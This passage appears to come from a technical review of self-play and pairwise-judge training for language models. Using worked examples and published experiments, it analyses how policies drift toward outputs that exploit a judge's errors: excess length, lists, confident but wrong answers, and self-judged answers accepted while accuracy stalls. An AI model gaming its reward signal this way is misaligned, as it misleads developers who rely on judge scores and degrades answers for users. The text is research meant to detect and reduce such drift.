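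A hidden check needs to be more independent of the judge than gpt-oss-120b was here. It might use known correct answers or human comparisons of responses, provided that neither the policy nor the judge is trained on the results. Reading 100 responses was enough to find the refusals, which any reader would recognise as bad. Invented references in an otherwise good answer would take longer to find, because someone would have to look them up.

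Small checks also miss the start of a decline. With 300 human comparisons between the current policy and the starting one, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.03. In the example, the true win rate falls from 0.61 at round 9 to 0.59 at round 12, a drop too small to distinguish from sampling error. By round 15 the win rate is 0.50, and the drop would probably be detectable. Developers who test only the final policy would see a win rate of about 0.50 and might conclude that training had achieved nothing, even though the round 9 policy was much better.

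## Does a moving opponent slow the drift or speed it up?

A moving opponent can slow the drift, speed it up, or even reverse it, depending on which answers lose to responses that exploit the judge's error. If even the best answers lose, self-play can reach the error sooner than training against a fixed opponent would. If only mediocre answers lose, self-play eventually moves away from the error, while training against a fixed opponent can keep rewarding it indefinitely.

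Two small examples show this. Each uses the same judge and update rule for both kinds of training. The fixed opponent is the starting policy, so a response's growth depends on J(y, start) in every round. In self-play, it depends on J(y, current), which changes as the policy does.

### When the error beats the best answers

In the earlier example, the judge prefers E to both A and B nine times in ten. In self-play, E's lead over A in win rate grows from 0.25 to 0.40 as B disappears, and E overtakes A after about 18 rounds. A fixed opponent keeps producing the B responses that A beats, so E's lead stays at 0.25 and E takes about 25 rounds to overtake A.

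The fixed opponent only delays the damage. At round 18, the policy trained against it still has a true win rate of 0.57 over the starting policy, compared with 0.34 for self-play. By round 30, more than three-quarters of the responses from the policy trained against the fixed opponent are E. The two methods are hard to tell apart in a short run. After five rounds, E's share is 0.7 percent in self-play and 0.6 percent against the fixed opponent.

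### When the error beats only mediocre answers

Now suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, E to B with probability 0.95, and A to E with probability 0.7. People would rank A first, B second and E last, so the judge's only ranking error is putting E above B. The starting policy is weaker than before and gives probabilities of 0.2 to A, 0.799 to B and 0.001 to E.

Most of the opponent's responses are now B, which E beats more reliably than A does. Against the starting policy, E wins 0.82 of its comparisons and A wins 0.74. If the opponent stays fixed, E keeps this lead of 0.08 and gradually replaces A, even though the judge prefers A when it compares the two directly.

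In self-play, E does better than A by 0.15 when the opponent gives B and worse by 0.2 when the opponent gives A or E. E's lead over A is therefore 0.35b − 0.2, where b is B's current share. The lead disappears once B's share falls below 4/7 (about 0.57), which happens after about four rounds. From then on, A gains on E in every round.

| Round | A, fixed opponent | E, fixed opponent | A, self-play | E, self-play |
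|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 67 | 0.49 | 0.510 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.935 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

In self-play, E's share keeps rising for a few rounds after the turning point, because A and E are both still replacing B. It peaks below 0.4 percent around round 8 and then declines. Developers who stopped the fixed-opponent run at round 20 would have a good model and no reason to suspect that further training would ruin it.

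This reversal can happen only if the judge compares responses directly. If the judge instead scored each response separately, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and E scored higher than A, E would have a better win rate than A against every opponent. E beats B at odds of 19 to 1 and A beats B at 4 to 1, so E would also beat A. With such a judge, the choice of opponent can change how fast the players drift but not where they end up.

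### The general rule

Under the exact update, each round changes the logarithm of E's odds against A by

η × [J(E, opponent) − J(A, opponent)]

The bracket is an average over the opponent's responses. When the opponent gives B, the term is J(E, B) − J(A, B). When it gives A, the term is J(E, A) − 1/2. When it gives E, the term is 1/2 − J(A, E), which equals J(E, A) − 1/2 by antisymmetry. So once self-play has eliminated B, E's lead is J(E, A) − 1/2, no matter how the policy divides its responses between A and E.

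Whether a moving opponent speeds up or slows the drift depends on how that number compares with E's lead against the starting policy. In the first example, the lead is 0.25 and the number is 0.40, so self-play speeds up the drift. In the second, the lead is 0.08 and the number is −0.20, so self-play reverses it. If the number is smaller than the lead but still positive, self-play slows the drift without preventing it. For example, if the judge in the second example preferred E to A with probability 0.55, E would overtake A after about 41 rounds against the fixed opponent and about 95 in self-play.

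Training against a fixed opponent therefore favors whatever beats the starting policy by the widest margin, while self-play favors whatever beats the strongest responses found so far, by the judge's standards. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the strongest responses keep changing, and E's lead can change sign repeatedly.

### An experiment that changed only the opponent

No experiment in the rest of this section both changes only the opponent and measures true quality. Munos and colleagues changed only the opponent, the policy that wrote the second response in each comparison. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. Every run started from the same fine-tuned model, lasted 10,000 steps, and used the same penalty for moving away from that model. Every run also used the same fixed pairwise judge, a 3-billion-parameter model that agreed with about 78 percent of human choices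 in a test set.

That opponent was a mixture of the current policy and the starting one:

opponent(y) ∝ current(y)^(1−β) × start(y)^β

Setting β to 0 gives self-play, while 1 gives a fixed opponent, and Munos and colleagues call the result of the latter the best response to the starting policy. In the second example above, an intermediate value only delays when A begins to gain on E, from round 4 to about round 5 for β = 0.25 and about round 15 for β = 0.75. B stays in the opponent's responses permanently only when β = 1.

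Munos and colleagues evaluated the finished policies by prompting PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, to choose between the policies' summaries. Each figure is based on 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of at most 0.023. The table also gives the training judge's figures, which include the penalty as well as the wins. They trained the "RLHF" policy on a separate reward model, with no opponent.

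| β | PaLM 2: win rate over start | PaLM 2: over RLHF | PaLM 2: over self-play | Training judge: over self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 0.983 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.125 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.592 | 0.547 |
| 0.25 | 0.989 | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| 0.375 | 0.987 | 0.561 | 0.545 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.406 |
| 0.625 | 0.982 | 0.436 | 0.451 | 0.244 |
| 0.75 | 0.965 | 0.284 | 0.310 | 0.185 |
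| 1 (fixed opponent) | 0.943 | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.082 |

Self-play beat the best response in 78.9 percent of comparisons judged by PaLM 2. The three mixtures from 0.125 to 0.375 did best overall, though the one at 0.25 beat self-play by less than the margin of error. It seems unlikely that the benefit of mixing falls and then rises again within this range, so some of these differences probably come from chance variation between training runs.

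Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent built from an average of the policy's past parameters, which lags behind the current policy. Of the two versions they evaluated, the one with the faster average won 44.5 percent of comparisons with self-play, and the one with the slower average won 36.2 percent.

The best response performed so poorly that Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits the judge's verdicts against one opponent. This would fit the second example, but the training judge's scores are evidence against it. Training against the fixed opponent maximizes the win rate over the starting policy, minus the penalty. On that measure, the best response scored 0.933 and self-play scored 0.981. The run had therefore failed to find the true best response, and a policy that had learned to exploit the judge against this opponent should have scored higher.

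A more likely explanation is that the opponent was too weak. Once a policy wins more than nine comparisons in ten, most of its responses earn nearly the same reward, which leaves little signal for training. Pollack and Blair's backgammon networks had the same problem with a weak fixed opponent. The RLHF policy had no moving opponent either, but a reward model's score can keep rising even after the policy easily beats the one it started from. In PaLM 2's comparisons, the RLHF policy beat the best-response policy 85.2 percent of the time and was about level with the self-play policy.

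Munos and colleagues say that they wanted to show how their method could work in practice, and that ranking the methods would take a larger evaluation. They used the same settings for every opponent rather than tuning them for each one. This helps isolate the effect of the opponent, but it may favour some opponents over others. For example, a penalty that suits self-play may be too strong when nearly every response already wins.

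### Why another model's verdict does not settle it

PaLM 2 took no part in training, but it stands in for human readers and may share some of the judge's errors. The first worked example illustrates how much a shared error can matter. At round 18, the training judge has a 0.66 probability of preferring the self-play policy to the one trained against a fixed opponent. A second judge with the weaker blind spot described earlier, which prefers E to A and B only six times in ten, would still favour self-play, with probability 0.54. People would favour it with probability only 0.34, so both judges pick the wrong policy.

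In the summarization experiment, the gap between self-play and the best response narrows similarly. Self-play scores 0.918 with the training judge and 0.789 with PaLM 2. A shared error could produce this pattern, but so could real improvement measured by a noisier evaluator.

The comparison with the RLHF policy is more suspicious. The training judge scored self-play at 0.741 against it, while PaLM 2 scored it at 0.489. Random errors in PaLM 2's verdicts could shrink an advantage but not remove it. Self-play was trained on the training judge and the RLHF policy was not, so some of self-play's apparent advantage may come from a habit that raises its score with that judge but not with PaLM 2. However, the training judge's figure also includes the penalty, which depends on how far each policy moved from its starting point. People would need to compare the summaries to find out which verdict was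 closer to the truth.

### Comparing responses within a group

Other researchers claim that comparing a model's responses with one another reduces reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) test this in *Pref-GRPO* with a text-to-image model. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and rewards each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. In their version, a judge compares every pair of images in a group of eight, and an image's win rate replaces its score.

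When Wang and colleagues trained on scores instead of pairwise judgments, the scores rose while the images got worse. Training with one scorer, HPSv2, led to garishly saturated images after about 160 steps, and training with another, UnifiedReward, led to unnaturally dark ones. They saw neither problem with the pairwise judge.

Their most useful experiment keeps the same scorer and changes only the form of the reward. They scored each group with UnifiedReward, compared every pair of scores to get win rates, and trained on the win rates. The table compares this run with the others. UniGenBench measures how well images follow their prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the evaluator, and the last three columns are automatic measures of image quality.

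| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rate from pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Changing only the form of the reward added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and replacing the scorer with a pairwise judge added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues still consider relative comparison the main stabilizing factor because the images in the win-rate run drifted much less toward darkness, a claim they support with a set of example images.

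The numbers don't help much, because all three measures of image quality also rose in the runs that produced the saturated and dark images. Gemini's verdicts are better supported, since they matched the majority of five human annotators on 83 percent of 400 test items. But those items test whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, and an image that is far too dark can still pass. UniGenBench scores fell in the HPSv2 run but rose in the UnifiedReward run.

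The proposed explanation also has a problem. Wang and colleagues argue that when the scores in a group are close together, dividing by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large rewards. Win rates are further apart, but GRPO divides them by a correspondingly larger standard deviation. Eight images with scores of 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.08 receive exactly the same final rewards whether GRPO uses the scores or the win rates.

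The two methods differ when one image's score stands out. The reward based on its score can reach about 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the top win rate in a group without ties is worth only about 1.5. Win rates therefore limit how strongly a single unusual image can pull the policy. The scorer still prefers the same images, so darker images still win if they score higher. Using win rates could therefore slow the drift without changing where it ends up.

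Wang and colleagues also reversed 10 percent of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the model's UniGenBench score fell by only 1.5 points. Because those errors were random, the result does not show how the method would perform if the judge consistently missed the same kind of flaw.

None of this compares a moving opponent with a fixed one, because the standard of comparison moves in every run. Even ordinary GRPO measures each image against others from the current policy when it subtracts the group's average.

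In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to creative writing. Their judge is a 32-billion-parameter language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and gives each a score from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of writing samples with known preferences. During policy training, they pick one response at random from each group as a temporary opponent. Responses that the judge consistently scores above the opponent receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive −1.

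The opponent improves with the policy, as in self-play. Jia and colleagues compare this method with GRPO using an ordinary reward model, starting from the same base model, and report that their method progresses more steadily and is more resistant to reward hacking. They hope to avoid, among other problems, stories that end with a long explanation of how well they meet the request. But the two runs differ in the judge, the form of the reward and the training algorithm, so the comparison cannot show what the moving opponent contributed. To compare the runs over the course of training, they use another reward model's score as a proxy for true quality, and that model may also score such explanations highly.

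Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiment, described in the previous section, is a reason for caution about both claims. It also rewarded each response by its win rate against others from the current policy, and the policy still learned to manipulate its judges.

### Several opponents at once

If a single opponent leads the policy in the wrong direction, a variety of opponents might help. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the preference game to any number of players, each trying to beat all the others. In the theoretical version, a response's probability grows according to its average win rate against the other players.

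By the general rule above, adding old versions of the policy as opponents would keep some B responses in the opponent pool. This would slow the drift in the first example, where E's lead is smallest against B, but prolong E's advantage in the second. Adding opponents is therefore not always safer, even in theory.

In the algorithm that Wu, Huang and colleagues ran, however, both responses in every comparison come from the current policy, so the judge never compares a new response with an old one. The training loss uses past versions of the policy as a baseline, measuring how far the current policy has shifted its odds between the winning and losing responses relative to them. In practice, these extra players act as additional reference policies.

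They trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the judge, and used GPT-5-mini to evaluate the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate after correcting for length rose with the number of players:

| Players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 53.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The three-player version also beat SPPO and INPO, which scored 56.0 and 56.1. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a model as evaluator, it scored 52.3, compared with 43.9 for SPPO and 48.0 for INPO. It also beat INPO on average when two other OpenAI models were the judges. Wu, Huang and colleagues chose the weights on past versions by searching over several values, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

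ArmoRM scores each response separately, so extra opponents could not have changed which responses it preferred. At most, they could have changed how quickly the policy moved toward those responses. The results are consistent with better optimization, and a policy that optimizes the judge more effectively also reaches the judge's errors sooner. There was little sign of damage on four mathematics and coding tests with known answers, where the three-player version averaged 48.1 and the starting model averaged 46.6. But three rounds may be too few for drift to appear, and these tests would not detect a habit like padding in ordinary conversation.

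A second version gives each of three players a different reward model. The players no longer share a single preference game, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies. Each player's own judge still decides its wins, but the loss ties its odds to those of the other players. If E fools only one judge, training does not reward the other two players for producing it, and they should slow the drift of the player whose judge it fools. If E fools all three judges, all three players will move toward it.

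On AlpacaEval 2.0, these players scored between 56.0 and 59.6, and each did better with three judges than with two. GPT-5-mini was again the evaluator, so the scores do not show whether the judges corrected one another's errors or shared them.

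## What happened in self-play against judges trained on human choices?

Unlike the judge in the worked examples, whose error was chosen in advance, a judge trained on human choices makes errors that nobody has listed. Early researchers on self-play hoped these errors would do less harm than a reward model's. Munos and colleagues suggested that direct comparison could avoid reward hacking, but they supported the idea only with an argument about the data each kind of model learns from, not with an experiment.

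### Why a pairwise judge might depend less on its data

Suppose people prefer y to y' with probability p, and the judge predicts q. Developers fit the judge by minimizing the average, over the pairs in the data, of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss on any one pair is smallest when q = p. A flexible enough pairwise judge can fit q separately for each pair, so it can reach q = p on all of them. If one pair appears ten times as often, its term counts ten times as much, but the best q for that pair is still p. With unlimited data, it therefore doesn't matter which policies wrote the responses.

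A reward model gives each response a single score and uses it in every comparison. If no set of scores fits all the pairs, the fit is a compromise, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. The group from the first section prefers a to c, c to d, and d to a. If each preference has a probability of 0.9 and the data cover the three pairs equally, all three scores come out equal. If instead 80 percent of the comparisons are between a and c, and the other two pairs make up 10 percent each, a gets the highest score and d the second highest. The reward model then predicts that people prefer a to d with probability 0.69, although they prefer d nine times in ten.

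This advantage disappears if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because one set of scores then fits every pair and a reward model can recover those scores from almost any data. The argument also applies only to pairs in the data. Munos and colleagues concede that with finite data or an imperfect model, "the quality of the approximation depends on the local quantity of collected data". For responses that are rare in the data, a pairwise judge has to extrapolate, just as a reward model does.

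### A test on summaries and conversations

Gupta and colleagues tested a setup close to the case of two copies and one fixed pairwise judge, comparing several training methods on two tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter judge on human choices and trained a 770-million-parameter policy. Using a judge larger than the policy is a common precaution against reward hacking. For helpfulness, the policy wrote an assistant's next turn in a conversation, and both judge and policy had 8 billion parameters.

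For self-play, they used Nash-EMA, the version from Munos and colleagues in which the opponent's parameters are an average of the policy's past parameters. For comparison, they trained policies with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the scores of a fixed reward model. They also tested two "pessimistic" methods of their own, P3O and PRPO, which adjust the judge against the policy during training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash compared the responses in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders.

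| Method | Judge | Opponent | Length on helpfulness | Lists on helpfulness | Length of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Reward model, fixed | None | 40–50% above P3O and PRPO | Nearly all responses | Well above the dataset's |
| Nash-EMA | Pairwise, fixed | Average of past versions | 40–50% above P3O and PRPO | Over half | Well above the dataset's |
| PRPO | Reward model, adjusted | Average of past versions | Somewhat above the dataset's | Closer to the dataset's | Close to that of summaries people preferred |
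| P3O | Pairwise, adjusted | Average of past versions | Somewhat above the dataset's | Closer to the dataset's | Close to that of summaries people preferred |

Self-play against a fixed judge drifted toward long responses full of lists. It produced fewer lists than REINFORCE, but its responses were about as long, so neither the pairwise judge nor the moving opponent prevented the drift. The moving opponent probably didn't cause the drift either, because P3O used the same kind of opponent and started with a pairwise judge fitted to the same data, and its responses stayed much shorter. The main difference was that P3O's judge changed during training. All the policies were limited to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which may have stopped the responses from growing further.

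Each policy's win rate over the starting policy kept improving according to the judge that trained it, so the training judges' scores gave no sign of a problem. REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods on this measure, but Gemini ranked it below them. When REINFORCE trained on summaries with a weak penalty, its win rate stayed near 100 percent with the training judge but fell steadily with Gemini. Nash-EMA, at its best penalty, showed no such fall, but Gemini's preference for its summaries levelled off below what the pessimistic methods reached.

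### One instruction changed the winner

For the helpfulness task, Gupta and colleagues first asked Gemini which response was more helpful. Nash-EMA did about as well against the starting policy as the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, which did not beat it in direct comparisons. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to Gemini sharing the training judge's preference for long responses and lists. When they changed only the instruction, asking Gemini to prefer responses that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

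The summarization results fit the same pattern, because the instructions for that task already described a rater who prefers "very short" summaries. Nash-EMA did poorly both times the instructions favoured brevity and well the one time they did not.

This doesn't prove that the long responses were worse, because the second instruction penalizes length by design and the evaluator was a language model both times. One of the sample posts is by someone whose knees and pelvis hurt when running, a year after having a baby. Nash-EMA's summary of it has 61 words and P3O's has 22, but the shorter one doesn't mention the birth, which anyone offering advice would probably want to know about.

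A win rate combines the difference in content with the evaluator's taste in length and format, and the two effects can't be separated from the win rate alone. Suppose one policy writes longer responses with slightly worse content, and the worse content lowers its log odds of winning by 0.2. If the extra length adds 0.5 for one evaluator and subtracts 0.5 for another, the policy wins 57 percent of comparisons with the first and 33 percent with the second.

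The evaluator's preferences can also affect training if developers use its results to choose settings. For each method, Gupta and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the best results with Gemini. For Nash-EMA, the chosen weight was 0.01 on summaries but 0.001 or less on helpfulness, where Gemini's instructions did not mention length. Choosing settings this way can remove the restraint on a habit that both the judge and the evaluator favor.

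### Signs of the same drift in SPPO

Wu and colleagues report both raw and length-corrected win rates for each round of SPPO, which helps show how much of the improvement came with longer responses. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table also covers their IPO run, which used the same starting model (Mistral-7B), prompts and judge (PairRM). Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, reprint results from another SPPO run, which started from Llama-3-8B.

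| Run | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral | Corrected win rate (%) | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| | Raw win rate (%) | 14.7 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| | Length (characters) | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| IPO, Mistral | Corrected win rate (%) | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| | Raw win rate (%) | 14.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| | Length (characters) | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
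| SPPO, Llama-3 | Corrected win rate (%) | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| | Raw win rate (%) | 22.6 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 39.9 |
| | Length (characters) | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 |

Over three rounds of SPPO, Mistral's responses grew 29 percent longer. The length-corrected win rate rose in every round, so length does not explain the whole gain. But from the first round to the third, the raw win rate rose by 7.5 points and the corrected one by only 3.7. Llama-3's responses grew only 9 percent longer, and its two win rates stayed close together. Both runs used PairRM, so the judge alone does not determine how much responses lengthen in three rounds.

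IPO shows a clearer decline. Its responses grew 65 percent longer, and its corrected win rate fell after the first round, though it stayed above the starting model's. PairRM still ranked the final IPO policy above SPPO's, as the first section described. Wu and colleagues also ran direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that widens the gap between the probabilities of winning and losing responses, and DPO's corrected win rate peaked at 24.2 percent in round 2 and then fell to 22.3. Wu and colleagues chose each method's settings by its PairRM win rate on held-out prompts, which would favour a policy that had learned PairRM's preferences.

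GPT-4 still decides every comparison behind the corrected win rate, so it is not strictly a hidden check. Wu and colleagues cite a 98 percent correlation between this benchmark and human evaluations. That is good evidence for comparisons between different models, but weaker evidence for comparisons between successive versions of a policy trained against a single judge.

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimize PairRM. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses from the final policy and kept the one PairRM ranked highest, which raised the corrected win rate from 28.5 to 32.1 percent. If PairRM's rankings of these responses had become misleading, the top-ranked ones should have been no better than the rest, or worse. The test is reasonable and suggests that PairRM's rankings were still useful on average after three rounds. But it would work best while a flaw was still spreading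 through the policy's responses, and it cannot detect a flaw that all 16 responses share, because PairRM then has no better alternative to select.

Tests of general ability were less encouraging. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral's score rose from 41.9 to 44.4 percent after two rounds of SPPO, then fell to 42.7 after the third. Mistral ended at 37.5 percent with IPO and 32.3 with DPO, both below its starting score. Wu and colleagues suggest that training toward PairRM's preferences may sometimes reduce general performance. The judge's errors could cause such a decline, but a model can also lose skills because its training no longer exercises them.

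### Confident verdicts on nearly identical responses

Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose a more specific cause of trouble in SPPO. They found that PairRM often gave win probabilities far from one half, even when the winning and losing responses had a similarity above 0.9. They measured similarity with a separate model that turns each text into a vector.

SPPO treats win rates as precise targets, so this overconfidence affects training directly. Suppose two responses differ only in that one has a heading, and PairRM estimates win rates of 0.95 for the one with the heading and 0.05 for the other. The update then has to make the first much more likely and the second much less likely, and the heading is the only difference it can use.

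Their remedy, S-SPPO, shrinks the target as the similarity S increases:

new win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (win rate − 1/2)

With S = 0.9, a win rate of 0.95 becomes 0.545. A second term in the loss pushes apart the network's internal representations of the two responses so that the model doesn't treat different responses as the same.

The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Random errors on near-identical responses would only slow learning, whereas drift requires the judge to favour the same irrelevant feature repeatedly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured how confident the verdicts were, which does not show whether the judge consistently favoured any feature. S-SPPO would also weaken correct verdicts on similar responses that differ in quality, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem where a single wrong digit is the only difference.

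The decline they want to prevent is small. On Llama-3, SPPO's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, fell from 8.01 after the first round to 7.93 after the third. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8, which they call a severe collapse, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose over the same rounds. These mixed results could be an early sign of drift or just noise.

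In the final round, S-SPPO scored higher than SPPO on both MT-Bench (8.22) and Arena-Hard (31.5). Its responses were also longer, averaging 2,287 characters to SPPO's 2,128 when Chen, Zhu and colleagues evaluated both methods on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. S-SPPO led by 5.4 points in raw win rate but only 2.7 after the length correction. The choice of evaluator changed the corrected win rate more than the choice of method did, since SPPO's was 38.8 percent with GPT-4 and 44.8 percent with GPT-4 Turbo.

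### Are pairwise verdicts easier to sway than single scores?

A pairwise judge compares both responses at once, so when their content is about equally good, its choice may depend on the most visible difference, such as length or a heading. A reward model can favor the same features, but only by changing a response's score. If two responses were otherwise tied, a small bonus for headings would rank the one with a heading first, but its predicted probability of winning would be close to one half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bonus would also change the log odds by the same amount against every opponent. A pairwise judge could instead give headings no weight in most comparisons and a lot of weight in a few.

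A direct test would add an irrelevant feature to the worse response in each pair and count how often each kind of judge changed its verdict. The available training results instead compare the quality of policies trained with each kind of judge.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model, based on Llama-3-8B, separately with a reward model and with a pairwise judge. Each run lasted three rounds, and the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. The table shows the finished models' results, with length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2.0.

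| Training loss | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 28.5 | 30.6 | 8.28 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.5 | 34.0 | 8.37 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 41.5 | 38.3 | 8.35 |

With INPO, results were about four points better with the pairwise judge on the first two benchmarks and almost the same on MT-Bench. This offers some support for the hope of Munos and colleagues. But the two judges were separate models, and the pairwise one may have been more accurate. Zhang and colleagues say that reward models predict human choices about 70 percent of the time and that pairwise models do clearly better. The evaluators may also share a bias with the pairwise judge. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Gemini also rated P3O, which used a pairwise judge, above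 PRPO, although neither showed much sign of lengthening its responses.

Reward models that give each answer a single score have many biases of their own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. To isolate the effect of length, they produced three answers to each of a set of mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. They then measured how often each reward model preferred each correct answer to the incorrect one. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the short and wordy correct answers to the incorrect one equally often.

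None of the five did. The oldest usually preferred the wordy correct answers, though it could barely tell right from wrong when answers were of similar length. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

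All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. A wrong answer scored higher when stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer was the hedged one. Training on these scores would reward a policy for sounding confident whether or not it was right. A pairwise judge such as PairRM may not have these biases, but replacing it with a reward model would not necessarily remove the judge's blind spots.

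### Which biases were inherited, and which did training amplify?

Fein and colleagues measured biases in the reward models before any policy was trained on them. Training can turn a small bias of this kind into a feature of nearly every response. Suppose 20 percent of the starting policy's responses are lists, and the judge prefers a list to equally good prose with probability 0.55. In the game with a penalty, the odds of a list at equilibrium are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.05/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. Lists then make up 29 percent of responses when τ = 0.1 and 97 percent when τ = 0.01.

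This can happen even when the judge is accurate. If 55 percent of people prefer the list and the judge predicts that correctly, the policy still ends up giving lists to almost everyone, including the other 45 percent. A high share of lists therefore shows that training amplified a preference, but not that the judge was wrong.

In Gupta and colleagues' summarization task, the average length of the summaries people preferred gives a rough baseline. Policies trained with P3O and PRPO ended up close to it, while Nash-EMA's summaries were much longer. People's choices could explain length up to the baseline, but the excess appeared during training against the fixed judge. The baseline is inexact because people might have preferred even longer summaries if they had seen any.

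SPPO's longer responses are harder to explain as a bias inherited from its judge, PairRM. When Wu and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from the starting Mistral model and kept the ones PairRM ranked highest, the average length fell from 1,676 characters to 1,529. Yet one round of training on PairRM's rankings raised the policy's average length to 1,855. In later rounds, the responses PairRM ranked highest were at most 2.5 percent longer than the policy's average, while each further round of training raised that average by 7 to 9 percent.

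A general preference for longer responses in PairRM would not produce this pattern. PairRM may have ranked a few very long failures from the starting model low, which would reduce the average length even if it otherwise favoured longer responses. But training also uses the response PairRM ranks lowest, and the loss determines how strongly the difference between responses changes the network. With the same judge and prompts, IPO's responses grew by more than twice as many characters as SPPO's. Some of the lengthening that looks like the judge's bias may therefore come from the training method.

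## What happened when training was checked against known answers?

Most of the experiments in the previous section used a language model as the evaluator, and that model may have shared the training judge's errors. Mathematics problems avoid this problem because researchers can use the known answer as a hidden check.

Zhou (2026) checked training against known answers in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where Qwen3 models judged their own answers and learned from the verdicts. This is probably the closest direct test of co-adaptive drift so far. It differs from the preference game because the judge scores each answer alone instead of comparing two, and is the same model as the policy.

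### Learning from accepted answers

In each iteration, the model writes four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions. It then scores each answer separately from 0 to 1, given the question but not the correct answer, and accepts those that score at least 0.5. When the model has accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two become a training pair for DPO. Each run has two iterations of at most 96 update steps each. The hidden check compares the model's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with the dataset's own answers.

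For Qwen3-4B, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three random seeds. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. After training, the model still got about four in five grade-school mathematics questions wrong, although the judge accepted more than nine in ten of its answers.

The judge would also accept more answers if the model improved, so a better measure of drift is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The figures above imply that this rate was at least 92 percent after training, a minimum that assumes the judge accepted every correct answer. On a smaller sample of 128 test questions, Zhou measured a rise in the rate from 65 to 89 percent.

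By the same arithmetic, at least 71 percent of the accepted test answers were wrong before training. If the training questions were similar, DPO was mostly making wrong answers more likely from the start.

Larger models did no better. The table gives averages over three seeds for the sample of 128 questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False-positive rate before | Acceptance after |
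|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.673 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.652 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.441 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.922 |

A sample this small could miss a change of a few points in accuracy, so the 4B model's result on the full test set is more reliable.

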